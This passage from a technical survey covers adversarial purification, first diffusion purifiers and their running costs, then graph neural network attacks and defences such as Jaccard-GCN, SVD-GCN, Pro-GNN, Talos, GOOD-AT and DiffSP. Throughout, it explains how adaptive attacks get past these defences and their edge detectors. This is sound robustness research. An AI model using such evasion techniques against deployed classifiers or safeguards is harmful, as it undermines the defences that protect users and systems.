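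Lin and colleagues describe the figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds, and their own checks suggest that a better attack would lower them. On 20 pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0%, but DC-4's only from 97.5% to 95.0%. On ten pages, DC-4's accuracy went from 70% to 75% when the attack budget rose from 8/255 to 24/255. A larger budget that doesn't help the attacker is one sign of obfuscated gradients, but ten pages are too few to be sure.

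### Running time and operation counts

On an H100, a graphics processor for data centres, the 200-run version of Divide-and-Conquer took 63.7 seconds to purify a TextVQA photograph once, while DC-4 took 1.4 seconds. On a shop page, they took 45.6 and 1.05 seconds. The slower version performed almost no better. Its clean accuracy on TextVQA was within a point of DC-4's under the same scoring, and on shop pages under the same attacks it scored 86.7% to DC-4's 85.0%.

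Tiling and voting add to the processing time. A shop page has to be split into 15 overlapping tiles, whereas DC-4 takes 0.29 seconds if it resizes the page instead. The TextVQA result with a loss of 4.0 points used 20 purifications per photograph, which take about 28 seconds when run one after another. These delays can add up, since an agent may look at dozens of screens in one task.

Nguyen and colleagues timed purifiers on ImageNet photographs, using the same type of processor for each. DiffPure took 4.1 seconds, Lee and Kim's multi-round purifier took 47.0, and NADD took 1.1. NADD also had the highest reported robust accuracy of the three, so the slower purifiers may take much longer than necessary.

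Mei, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to label an image. The count is 1.12 billion with ResNet-18, a common classifier, and 14.26 trillion with DiffPure, almost 13,000 times as many. Their own system, which needs 27.09 billion, is a diffusion model that translates the image into one of several fixed patterns, one for each class, and the nearest pattern gives the label. The output doesn't have to look like a photograph, so the network can be small (9.4 million parameters, cut from 237 million) and needs few steps.

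With this saving, the system loses the main convenience of purification. It is itself the classifier and has to train on the classes, so it can't protect a model already in use. Mei and colleagues report better robustness than DiffPure's, but their main comparison uses BPDA with averaging. They also note that diffusion-based defences are hard to test fully because they need so much computation.

### Purifying in one step

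Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, reduced denoising to a single run of the network. Their purifier, OSCP, uses a consistency model, which learns from a diffusion model to jump from any point on the denoising path straight to its end:

f(zₜ, t) = f(zₛ, s) for any two noise levels t and s on the same path

Here z is a compressed version of the image. Ordinary consistency training covers only Gaussian noise ε, so Lei and colleagues add an attack δ to the noise and train the network to recover the clean z:

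zₜ* = √α(t) · z + √(1 − α(t)) · (ε + δ)

OSCP also receives an edge map of the input, which helps it keep shapes in place. *DBLP* (2025) likewise combines a distilled diffusion model with edge maps.

On ImageNet, OSCP took about 0.1 seconds per image, while DiffPure took about 11 seconds on the same processor. A ResNet-50 classified 80.6% of clean images correctly without a purifier, 77.6% with OSCP and 75.8% with DiffPure.

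OSCP's robustness is less certain. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, OSCP kept 74.2% accuracy and DiffPure kept 73.0%. But DiffAttack had reduced DiffPure to 28.1% with the same type of classifier and budget, so the AutoAttack test is weak evidence of robustness against an informed attacker. Under an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, at 8/255, OSCP kept 59.0% with the ResNet-50 and 34.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 53.8% and 16.6% for DiffPure.

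That attack took only ten steps, and Lei and colleagues didn't average its gradients because, they argued, a consistency model is deterministic. But OSCP adds random noise to the image before the consistency model runs. Since OSCP uses only one denoising step, exact gradients take little compute, and a stronger test would be easy to run.

One-step purification also loses detail. OSCP's outputs were further from the clean photographs than the attacked images were, with an LPIPS perceptual distance of 0.24 compared with 0.15. Its experiments cover objects and faces, where losing detail matters less than it does in small text.

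CLIPure, a purifier that Fu and colleagues compared with DiffCAP, is faster still, at 0.01 seconds per image, because it cleans an embedding instead of the pixels. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified images attacked at 4/255 with 84.6% accuracy using CLIPure and 81.1% using DiffCAP. In front of LLaVA, however, CLIPure left the caption score at 3.4, while DiffCAP restored it to 116.9. CLIPure cleans only the embedding that summarises the image, and LLaVA writes its captions mainly from the image's other embeddings.

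## Cleaning graphs by fixed rules

Unlike AuditVotes, most graph purifiers have no estimate of how many edges to remove and add, because an attacker may have edited the graph anywhere, by any amount within the budget. The first relied on a fixed rule about what clean graphs look like, such as that linked papers share some vocabulary, and removed whatever didn't fit.

### How attacks on graphs differ from attacks on images

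Unlike a pixel, which can change by a single brightness step, an edge is either present or absent. The gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in an edge's weight, but an attacker has to change the weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) show in *EvA* that the gradient can even have the wrong sign, and that two edits which each lower the loss can raise it when made together. The gradient also has an entry for every pair of nodes, and a citation graph with 170,000 papers has over 14 billion pairs.

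Attackers can still adapt PGD to graphs. They let each entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1 during the optimisation and treat the size of the change as the probability of flipping that edge. They then draw many sets of flips within the budget and keep the most damaging one.

One edit also affects many predictions, because a two-layer GCN classifies each node using everything within two steps of it. If each paper has about four links, a single false edge affects the predictions for its two endpoints and their neighbours, or around ten papers.

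Purifiers for photographs can use a generative model already trained on a huge collection of clean images. The designers of the first graph purifiers had nothing comparable. A citation network is usually a single graph, and the attacker may have altered it before the defender saw it.

Budgets are harder to justify too, because nobody can look at a graph and judge whether its meaning has changed. The usual budget simply limits the number of edited edges, Δ:

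‖Ã − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ

The left side counts the entries that differ between the attacked matrix Ã and the clean matrix A. The factor of 2 is there because every edge appears twice in the matrix. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy across all test nodes, and its budget is set as a share of the graph's edges. A local attack targets one node, and its budget is set relative to that node's degree (its number of neighbours).

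Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a global budget alone allows an attacker too much. On Cora-ML, 5% of the edges is 798 changes by their count, which seems to include each edge in both directions, while the average paper has 5.68 links. An attacker could replace all the links of many papers, whose original labels might then no longer fit. Gosch and colleagues therefore also limit the changes around each node.

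### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, so the GNN's parameters stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, and the GNN learns from the altered version. The poisoning attacker's problem is:

maximise over Ã: L_attack( f_θ*(Ã, X), y ), where θ* minimises the training loss on Ã

In an evasion attack, θ* comes from training on the clean graph A instead. Poisoning is harder to optimise because changing the graph also changes the trained model. Metattack, a widely used global poisoning attack, backpropagates through the entire training run to find the most damaging edge, flips it, and repeats.

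*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes credit-card fraudsters who make a few transactions with high-credit users to look respectable. This is evasion if the fraud detector has already finished training, and poisoning if it later trains on those transactions.

### Why a defender shouldn't test on a graph it has memorised

In transductive learning, the model trains on the whole graph, including the test nodes and their edges, with only the test labels hidden. In inductive learning, the test nodes are absent during training and join the graph later. The common citation datasets were built for the transductive setting, and most early work on robust GNNs used it.

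This gives the defender a loophole against evasion attacks. The defender has seen the clean graph during training, so it can store a copy and classify that instead of the attacked graph. Gosch and colleagues prove that this makes robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy for any GNN and any attack budget. Replacing the input with the stored copy is perfect purification by the usual definition, but it would be useless on a graph with new papers.

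A trained model can exploit the same loophole without anyone intending it. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the reported gain from one earlier method of adversarial training on graphs came from self-training. In self-training, one model guesses labels for the test nodes from the clean graph, and a second model trains on those guesses. With a more flexible GNN, the combination gave almost perfect robustness on Cora, because the model could memorise the guessed label for each paper's features and ignore the edges.

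Inductive testing closes the loophole, which is why Lee and Park use it, as do Akhondzadeh and colleagues. Poisoning also closes it, because the defender never has a clean graph to store. A fixed rule works in either setting because it needs only the graph it is cleaning.

### Dropping edges between dissimilar nodes

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class or similar features, and it is why averaging over neighbours helps a GNN. In the versions of two citation networks that Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) used in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, 80.4% of the edges in Cora ML and 73.6% in Citeseer connect papers of the same class.

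*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that existing attacks added edges more often than they removed them, and tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. Wu and colleagues also let a GCN learn a weight for every edge of an attacked graph. This model gave low weights to most edges between dissimilar papers. It correctly classified one paper in the graph with 91.2% confidence, where the ordinary GCN had misclassified it with 99.8% confidence.

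They concluded that a simple filter might do as well. Jaccard-GCN computes the similarity of every linked pair before training and deletes the edge if the score is too low. For papers u and v, described by which dictionary words they contain, the score is:

J(u, v) = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

M₁₁ is the number of words in both papers, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ are the numbers of words in only one of them. Suppose u contains 20 of the dictionary words, v contains 15, and they share 5. Then 15 words occur only in u and 10 only in v, so J = 5/30, or about 0.17, and the filter keeps the edge. If they share no words, J = 0 and the filter deletes the edge.

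Wu and colleagues describe an attack on a paper with three links. The attack removed a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers with a similarity of 0. The filter deletes both added links but can't restore the missing one.

The filter had almost no effect on clean accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues then attacked 40 nodes in each graph with four methods and retrained the GCN on each attacked graph. The filter raised the share of these nodes that the GCN classified correctly from at most 5% to between 60% and 77.5% on Cora-ML and between 77.5% and 82.5% on Citeseer.

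Wu and colleagues called the defence attack-independent because it worked against all four attacks. But none of the four was designed to account for the filter, so the result shows only that they tended to target edges of a similar kind. The filter also needs node features. It can't be applied to Polblogs, a network of political blogs that the same researchers used for their attacks, because the blogs have no features.

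### Keeping only the strongest patterns

SVD-GCN uses the pattern of edges across the whole graph. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each singular value σᵢ is the strength of a pattern, and the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ describe which nodes belong to it. Keeping the first r terms gives the closest approximation of rank r, meaning one made of only r patterns.

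Suppose ten papers all cite one another, each is also linked to itself, and an attacker adds one false edge from the group to a paper outside it. The strongest pattern is the group itself, with a singular value of about 10. If the purifier keeps only this pattern, the real edges keep a weight of about 1, while the false edge's weight falls from 1 to about 0.1.

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues chose this approach in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* after studying Nettack, a local attack that flips one edge or feature at a time. They compared the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after the attack and found that it changed the small ones but hardly affected the large ones.

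If an attacker edits n edges around one node, the changes form a star, whose largest singular value is √n. Nettack makes two more edits than the target has neighbours, so for a paper with three links the value is √5, or about 2.2. Entezari and colleagues reasoned that the purifier discards the attack if the smallest singular value it keeps is larger than the attack's. With r = 10, they estimated that only 0.19% of the papers in Cora-ML have enough links for an attack on them to exceed this threshold.

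They applied the approximation to both the edges and the features, retrained the GCN, and measured accuracy on the 40 target nodes of each data split. On Cora-ML, accuracy rose from 1% to 59% under Nettack and fell from 82% to 76% without an attack. On Citeseer, it rose from 2% to 64% under Nettack and fell from 83% to 80% without an attack.

Unlike Wu and colleagues, Entezari and colleagues designed an attack on their own defence. LowBlow takes Nettack's changes and replaces their strongest patterns with those of the clean graph, so that the approximation keeps the changes. It reduced the purified GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 35%. Entezari and colleagues considered LowBlow a minor threat because it visibly changes how many links the best-connected nodes have. When they allowed only edits that preserved the degree distribution, the attack again appeared in the weak patterns, and they concluded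 that unnoticeable attacks always do.

The low-rank approximation gives almost every pair of nodes some weight, which turns a sparse graph into a full matrix. For a graph with 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, the matrix has about 6 million entries. *GARNET* (2022), a later graph purifier, was designed to avoid this drawback. *GARNET* also notes that defences based on homophily do poorly on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes usually differ.

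### Learning the graph and the classifier together

A purifier that works before training can't tell which edges the classifier needs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, points out that it may delete normal edges by mistake. Pro-GNN, the method of Jin and colleagues, therefore gives up the separation between the two modules. It treats the cleaned graph S as something to learn alongside the GNN's parameters θ:

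minimise over S and θ: ‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖∗ + λ · (feature differences across edges) + γ · L_GNN(θ, S)

The first term keeps S close to the received graph A, and the second favours few edges. The third is the sum of the singular values of S, which favours a low rank. The fourth penalises edges between nodes with different features, as Jaccard-GCN does. The last is the classification loss on the labelled nodes.

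In each round of training, Pro-GNN takes a gradient step on S, shrinks its singular values and then its entries, and clips the entries to the range from 0 to 1. It then updates the GNN on the new graph.

The terms come from an analysis of Metattack. Jin and colleagues found that this attack raises the rank of the adjacency matrix and tends to connect nodes with different features, and that removing the false edges lowers the rank faster than removing normal ones. The table gives their percentage accuracies on Cora after Metattack poisoned the graph.

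| Share of edges changed | Undefended GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 |

Jin and colleagues also trained a GCN with all edges removed, which classifies each paper only by its own words, and it reached 62.1% accuracy. With a quarter of the edges changed, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN both did worse than that, so discarding the graph would have been a better defence than cleaning it with either method. Pro-GNN still did better than the GCN without edges.

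To test whether joint learning mattered, Jin and colleagues built a version that first cleans the graph with the same terms and then trains the GNN. It did well against large perturbations but failed to defend against small ones. This suggests that the classification loss helps Pro-GNN keep useful edges when most of the graph is intact. But Metattack again didn't take the defence into account, so the comparison doesn't show which version would better resist an attacker who knows about it.

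### The adaptive re-evaluation

Mujkanovic and colleagues re-evaluated graph defences, much as the 2018 study had re-evaluated image defences. They surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Designers usually computed an attack on an undefended GCN, or a linear version of it, and then tested their defence on the resulting graph.

"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" sorts defences into groups and tests one from nearly every group, usually the most cited, chosen before any experiments were run. Three of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN, clean or learn the graph. The other four change the training or the GNN itself, for instance by giving less weight to neighbours that look unusual.

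They attacked each of the seven defences in four settings, combining global or local attacks with evasion or poisoning, on Cora ML and Citeseer. Global budgets went up to 15% of all edges, and local budgets up to twice the target's degree. They also adjusted the settings of each defence and of the undefended GCN to make them more robust without losing clean accuracy. For each budget, they counted only the most successful attack.

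A first version of the attack that broke Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour. Edges that the filter deletes have a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack avoids them without modification. For Nettack, Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded the edges that the filter would delete.

SVD-GCN took three days. Its gradients are unstable because a small change to the graph can alter the singular vectors considerably. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the purifier with a stand-in while computing gradients, much as BPDA does for images:

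LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W

LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA is the attacker's change, and W weights each possible edge by how much of it the approximation would keep. The attacked graph was then tested on the real purifier. The weights are high for edges to the few nodes that dominate the strongest patterns, and the successful attacks did add many links to high-degree nodes.

Such edges survive because they fit patterns that the approximation already keeps. For example, a paper with 100 links forms a star, which two patterns reproduce exactly. If the attacker links one more paper to it, the result is still a star, so an approximation that keeps those two patterns keeps the false edge in full. Entezari and colleagues had estimated that 0.19% of papers in Cora-ML, or about five, have so many links that the purifier might miss an attack on them. They treated these papers only as possible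 targets, but an attacker can also link a different target to them.

A successful attack on Pro-GNN required several techniques together. At first, an attack worked only if Pro-GNN trained with the same random numbers as the attacker's copy. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore attacked several copies with different random numbers, left out the low-rank term when computing gradients, and started from a perturbation that already worked on a plain GCN.

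### How much robustness was left

To compare defences across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of edited edges. For global attacks, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. A score of 0% means the defence is no better than that network, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For local attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

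On average, these scores were 40% lower in relative terms (for example, 30% instead of 50%) under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons. The transferred global attacks in this study were probably stronger than those in most of the original papers, so the scores in those papers may be too high by an even larger margin.

SVD-GCN did worst. On Cora ML, its accuracy was below 24% with only 2% of the edges (about 100) changed. Random guessing among the seven classes would give 14%, and classifying papers by their words alone would have been far more accurate than SVD-GCN.

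Under global attacks, almost half of the seven defences were less robust than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, which don't clean the graph by a rule beforehand, kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. The results also differed between the two datasets, which most designers use to develop their defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw no trade-off between accuracy and robustness among these models.

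"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" comes with a collection of attacked graphs, published as a first test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but passing is weak evidence of robustness because the graphs weren't designed to attack the new defence. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass if the collection didn't include the graphs designed to attack it.

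Even the adaptive figures are only upper bounds on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them. EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, needs only the system's outputs, so a purifier can't stop it by including a step that has no useful gradient. It starts with many random sets of edge flips, keeps those that lower accuracy most, combines and alters them, and repeats. In their experiments, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

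### Why a rule drawn from one attack is easy to satisfy

Wu and colleagues, Entezari and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues each compared clean graphs with graphs altered by existing attacks, found a property of clean graphs that the attacks disrupted, and built a purifier to restore it. But those attacks were not penalised for disrupting the property. They added edges that joined dissimilar nodes or changed the high-rank part of the graph's spectrum because such edges were the easiest way to fool an undefended GCN. Once a purifier removes such edges, an attacker can look for the most harmful edges that the purifier would keep.

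An attacker can usually find plenty of edges to add that a similarity filter won't delete. A graph of 2,485 papers has about 3 million possible pairs. If each paper contained 18 words drawn at random from a dictionary of 1,433, two papers would share at least one word about 20% of the time. A filter that deletes only edges between papers with no words in common would then allow around 600,000 pairs, and an attacker with a budget of 2% of the edges needs about 100. Real papers share words more often than this, especially within a topic, but many pairs on different topics will pass too.

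A fixed rule relies on a property that only correlates with harm. Two papers can share several words and still belong to different classes. A stricter threshold excludes more of these pairs, but it also deletes real citations.

A purifier that only deletes edges also can't restore edges that an attacker has deleted. Mujkanovic and colleagues found deletions especially effective against GNNGuard, which gives no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and against GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Penalty terms like those in Pro-GNN are vulnerable too, since the attacker can add the same terms to the attack's objective and search for harmful changes that keep them low.

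### Talos

In *Talos*, a purifier from 2024, Li, Wu and colleagues cite the adaptive re-evaluation but explain the weakness of earlier defences differently. They argue that these defences were vulnerable partly because they looked only at direct neighbours. An attacker can harm paper A without changing A's own links by connecting its neighbour B to an unrelated paper C, whose features then reach A through B.

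Talos therefore measures homophily over routes of every length:

Hom = Σₖ αᵏ · ⟨Aᵏ, J⟩ = ⟨(I − αA)⁻¹, J⟩

Each entry of Aᵏ counts the k-step routes between two nodes, and the matching entry of J is their Jaccard similarity. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the products. The factor α reduces the influence of longer routes and must be small enough for the sum to converge. With α = 0.05, two papers with a similarity of 0.2 and three two-step routes between them contribute 0.05² × 3 × 0.2, or 0.0015.

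Deleting an edge removes every route that uses it, which lowers the total similarity between nodes. Talos deletes the edges whose removal would lower this total least. It estimates the loss once for all edges from the matrix MJM, where M = (I − αA)⁻¹, instead of recalculating it after each deletion. It uses a validation set to choose how many edges to delete.

After Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, Talos had 65.3% accuracy on Cora, compared with 61.0% for Jaccard-GCN and 52.4% for an undefended GCN. On a network of photography products sold on Amazon, the figures were 87.0%, 79.7% and 57.7%. On Cora, cleaning and training with Talos took 0.6 seconds in total, about as long as training a plain GCN, while Pro-GNN took 974 seconds.

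Pro-GNN reached 53.1% in this comparison. Jin and colleagues had measured 69.7% with the same attack altering the same share of edges, even though the undefended GCN did worse in their experiment than it did here. The ranking of these defences evidently depends a good deal on how each team sets up the attack and the models.

Li and colleagues report no attack designed against Talos. They computed Metattack on a plain GCN. They also used PGD and a more scalable gradient attack, but don't describe adapting either to the purifier. Their results therefore have the same limitation as the 2019 results for Jaccard-GCN. An adaptive attack could start by adding false edges to high-degree nodes. Many routes pass through these nodes, so such an edge can have high total similarity and escape deletion even if its endpoints have nothing in common.

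## Edge detectors and diffusion models as graph purifiers

Instead of applying a fixed rule, later purifiers learn from examples which edges to distrust.

### Training detectors on attacked edges

GOOD-AT, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, builds on a difference between graphs and images. A purifier can rarely restore a perturbed pixel exactly, but it can completely remove a false edge that it has identified. Li and colleagues therefore use attacks to train a detector of false edges rather than to train the classifier. They also argue that adversarial training can teach a GNN outdated labels for nodes whose links an attack has mostly replaced.

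GOOD-AT works in four steps:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and fix its parameters.
2. Attack this GCN several times with PGD. Each run draws its edge flips at random, so each gives a different attacked graph.
3. For each attacked graph, train a small neural network, the detector, to tell the attacker's edges from the original ones.
4. At test time, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, and pass the remaining graph to the GCN.

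The detector receives four lists of numbers for an edge between nodes u and v:

e = [ h_u, h_v, x_u, x_v ]

Here x is a node's features and h is the GCN's output for that node. The attacker changes only edges, so x stays the same, but the attack can distort h because h depends on the surrounding edges.

If an edge is deleted whenever any one detector flags it, adding detectors catches more false edges but also deletes more real ones. Suppose each detector independently catches half of the false edges. Five detectors together miss about 3% of them, and twenty miss about one in a million. But if each detector also flags 1% of the real edges, twenty could delete 18% of the real graph. In practice, these false alarms seem to do little harm. On Cora, going from five detectors to twenty raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.3% on the clean graph, and from 73.4% to 76.8% after a PGD attack that changed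 15% of the edges.

The purifier depends on the classifier because the GCN determines which edges are attacked and half of each edge's description. Lee and Park object that such descriptions miss finer structural differences between clean and false edges. Li and colleagues found that detectors trained with a GCN also protected three other types of GNN, so the dependence isn't strict, although the detectors presumably still need the original GCN's outputs.

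Detectors have to be very accurate because real edges far outnumber false ones. *EDoG* (2022), an earlier detector, reached an AUC of up to 0.8 without knowing the type of attack, meaning that at best it gave a random false edge a higher suspicion score than a random real one 80% of the time. At this AUC, in a graph with 5,000 real and 250 false edges, a threshold that catches half of the false edges would also delete about 585 real ones, nearly five for each false edge removed. This estimate assumes that the scores of each kind follow bell curves of equal width.

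### Attacks that avoid the detectors

Li and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks on GOOD-AT. One optimises the edge flips as usual, then discards any edge that the detectors flag and draws others until it has used up the budget. The other adds the detectors' average output to the attack's loss as a penalty. The table gives percentage accuracies on Cora.

| Share of edges changed | Undefended GCN, plain PGD | GOOD-AT, plain PGD | GOOD-AT, flagged edges discarded | GOOD-AT, detector penalty |
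|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| 9% | 72.2 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| 15% | 66.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

The GCN has no further protection against added edges that pass every detector. Accuracy stays at 76.5% because these edges do less harm than the ones PGD would otherwise choose. Li and colleagues hypothesize, but don't prove, a general trade-off in which the most harmful edges differ most from real ones and are therefore easiest to detect.

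A better attack might do more damage. The discarding attack applies the detectors only after the optimisation, so it never searches for the most harmful set of edges that they would not delete. The penalty uses the average of the detectors' outputs, although a single detector is enough to delete an edge. The attack with the penalty also did less damage than the simpler attack, which suggests that it was poorly optimised. Differences in set-up matter too. In the experiment with twenty detectors, plain PGD at 15% left 76.8% accuracy, about the same as the strongest adaptive attack in the table.

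These tests were also transductive, meaning that the detectors had trained on every real edge of the graph they later cleaned, and may have partly memorised them. Li and colleagues also ran an inductive test. After PGD had changed 10% of the edges, accuracy on Cora was 76.0% with GOOD-AT, 70.3% with Jaccard-GCN and 59.3% with an undefended GCN. On Citeseer, the figures were 69.2%, 59.8% and 49.8%. GOOD-AT therefore doesn't need to have seen the test nodes' edges, but this attack wasn't adapted to the detectors, and none of the experiments combines new nodes with an adaptive attack.

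### Learning from a poisoned graph

GOOD-AT needs a clean graph for training, which a defender may not have after a poisoning attack. Li and colleagues found that existing poisoning attacks concentrate their changes around the training nodes, which a defender can exploit. In Cora, 81% of the clean edges connect two test nodes, compared with only 0.8% of the edges that Metattack changes at a 5% budget. Their defence predicts labels for test nodes from the features alone, cuts the links between training and test nodes, and trains a GCN on the test part of the graph. An attacker can evade this defence by spreading the changes evenly, but the attack becomes weaker. With 20% of the edges changed, an undefended GCN had 66.8% accuracy under the spread-out attack and 60.3% under the original.

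Refine-then-classify methods instead try to learn reliable descriptions of the nodes from the poisoned graph, without labels, before training a classifier. STABLE, from 2022, starts with a rough pass that removes the most suspicious edges. It then learns node descriptions through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching descriptions to related items and different ones to unrelated items. STABLE matches each node with a summary of the whole graph. It uses the descriptions to delete edges between dissimilar nodes and add edges between similar ones before training a modified GCN.

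Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Refine then Classify*, question the use of a whole-graph summary because they found that it hardly changed as attacks on Cora grew stronger, so it gives the network little information about the damage. With 25% of the edges changed, 73.1% of the nodes' nearest neighbours in the original features were no longer nearest neighbours in STABLE's descriptions. The training had disturbed the features, even though an attack on edges leaves them intact.

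Their method, GRANCE, compares local neighbourhoods instead. It adds edges between nodes with similar features, then makes two versions of the graph. One loses all edges between dissimilar nodes, and the other loses only a random selection of them. The differences between the versions should consist mainly of false edges. GRANCE trains a network to describe each node in the same way in both versions, and to give similar descriptions to its neighbours and to nodes with similar features:

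loss for node i = −log( pos / (pos + neg) )

Here pos adds up the similarities between node i and the nodes it should resemble, with less weight for unreliable neighbours, and neg adds up its similarities to all other nodes. The final GNN can give a neighbour a negative weight, so a suspicious link pushes the two nodes' descriptions apart. Zhuang and colleagues report better results than STABLE's. However, the two versions still come from a feature-similarity filter with the same weakness as Jaccard-GCN's.

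### Starting from a cleaner part of the graph

*Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses another problem with learned descriptions. A GNN averages over neighbours, so a false edge makes the descriptions of its two endpoints more alike. In the paper's tests on attacked graphs, the similarity between endpoints had almost the same distribution for false edges as for real ones.

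The method begins with an anomaly detector that compares each node's features with a small sample of its surroundings. A node is suspicious if it matches its own surroundings no better than those of a random node. Each edge receives the average suspicion score of its endpoints, and the method deletes the edges with the highest scores. This leaves a rough graph G with fewer false edges but also fewer real ones.

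The second stage tries to recover the real ones. An encoder f learns to describe the nodes of G. The method then returns a random group of deleted edges to make a candidate graph G′, and measures how much worse the encoder describes it:

pollution = I(G, f(G)) − I(G′, f(G′))

I is the mutual information between a graph and its description, meaning how much one reveals about the other. If the pollution is below 0.0005, the candidate becomes the new G; otherwise the method rejects it. Either way, the encoder trains further on the current G, and the cycle repeats.

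When PGD changed 20% of the edges in Cora, this method had 67.0% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for STABLE and 60.3% for the same type of encoder without a defence. On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 medical papers, it had 54.7% accuracy, while STABLE had 41.1%, slightly less than the 42.8% without a defence. Feng and colleagues also tried Metattack and random changes, but describe no attack adapted to their purifier. They acknowledge that the method relies on homophily. An attacker could try to add edges between nodes with low anomaly scores, since those edges would stay in the rough graph from the start.

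When a graph's nodes are documents, a language model can judge an edge from the texts at both ends. In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller language model on GPT-4's judgements to find malicious edges, and used another model to suggest missing edges. An attacker who edits only edges can't change the texts, but can look for documents in different classes that use similar language, and link them.

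### Noise made of edge changes

Graph diffusion uses random edge changes in place of Gaussian noise. At each step, every pair of nodes keeps its current state with probability 1 − β. With probability β, the process draws a new state, which is an edge with probability p. The chance of an edge after the step is:

(1 − β) · A + β · p

A is 1 if the pair had an edge before and 0 if it didn't. Many models set p to the share of pairs that have an edge in clean graphs, so that the noise keeps the number of edges roughly constant.

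Take five papers, A to E. In the clean graph, A, B and C are all linked to one another and D is linked to E, so four of the ten possible pairs have an edge and p = 0.4. An attacker adds a false edge between C and D. With β = 0.2, these are the probabilities for every pair, which together form the transition matrix:

| | No edge after | Edge after |
|---|---|---|
| No edge before | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Edge before | 0.12 | 0.88 |

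One random draw might delete A–B and add B–E, leaving A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E and B–E. The false edge C–D had the same 88% chance of surviving as each real edge.

After three steps, a pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.71 if it started with one and 0.20 if it didn't. The denoising network receives this noisy graph and estimates which pairs started with an edge. Seeing an edge multiplies the odds that it was there originally by 0.71/0.20, or about 3.6. If the rest of the graph implies a 10% chance that C–D was an original edge, seeing C–D raises that chance to 29%. For A–C, seeing the edge would raise a 70% chance to 89%. The purifier then draws a slightly less noisy graph from these estimates and repeats.

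The noise therefore doesn't target false edges, so purification depends on what the network has learned about clean graphs. The noise can also do more damage than the attack. Cora has 5,278 edges, and enough noise to redraw half of all node pairs would delete about 2,600 of them and add about as many random ones. A 10% attack changes only about 530 edges.

### DiffSP

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, try to limit this damage by adding more noise near nodes that look attacked. Their purifier, DiffSP, finds each node's k nearest neighbours in the classifier's last hidden layer and uses their distances r₁ to r_k to estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID):

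LID = −1 / ( average of log(rⱼ / r_k) )

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5. Luo and colleagues expect attacked nodes to have a high LID because an attack moves them away from the simple pattern that clean nodes follow. An edge's score is the product of its endpoints' LIDs.

DiffSP uses an ordinary diffusion network and varies when each edge starts denoising, because a network that had to remove a different amount of noise from every edge would be hard to train. Edges with high scores go through most of the denoising, while edges with low scores start near the end, when little noise remains.

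DiffSP also guides the denoising to keep it from producing a plausible but different graph. It estimates transfer entropy, which is how much information the attacked graph provides about the next graph beyond what the current one provides, and tries to increase it. As with guided image purifiers, this pulls the output towards an input that contains the attack, and Luo and colleagues found that strong guidance lowered accuracy. They intend the guidance to weaken as the noise disappears. However, their published formula divides its strength by 1 − α, where α falls from 1 to 0 as noise is added, so the guidance would grow stronger towards the end of denoising.

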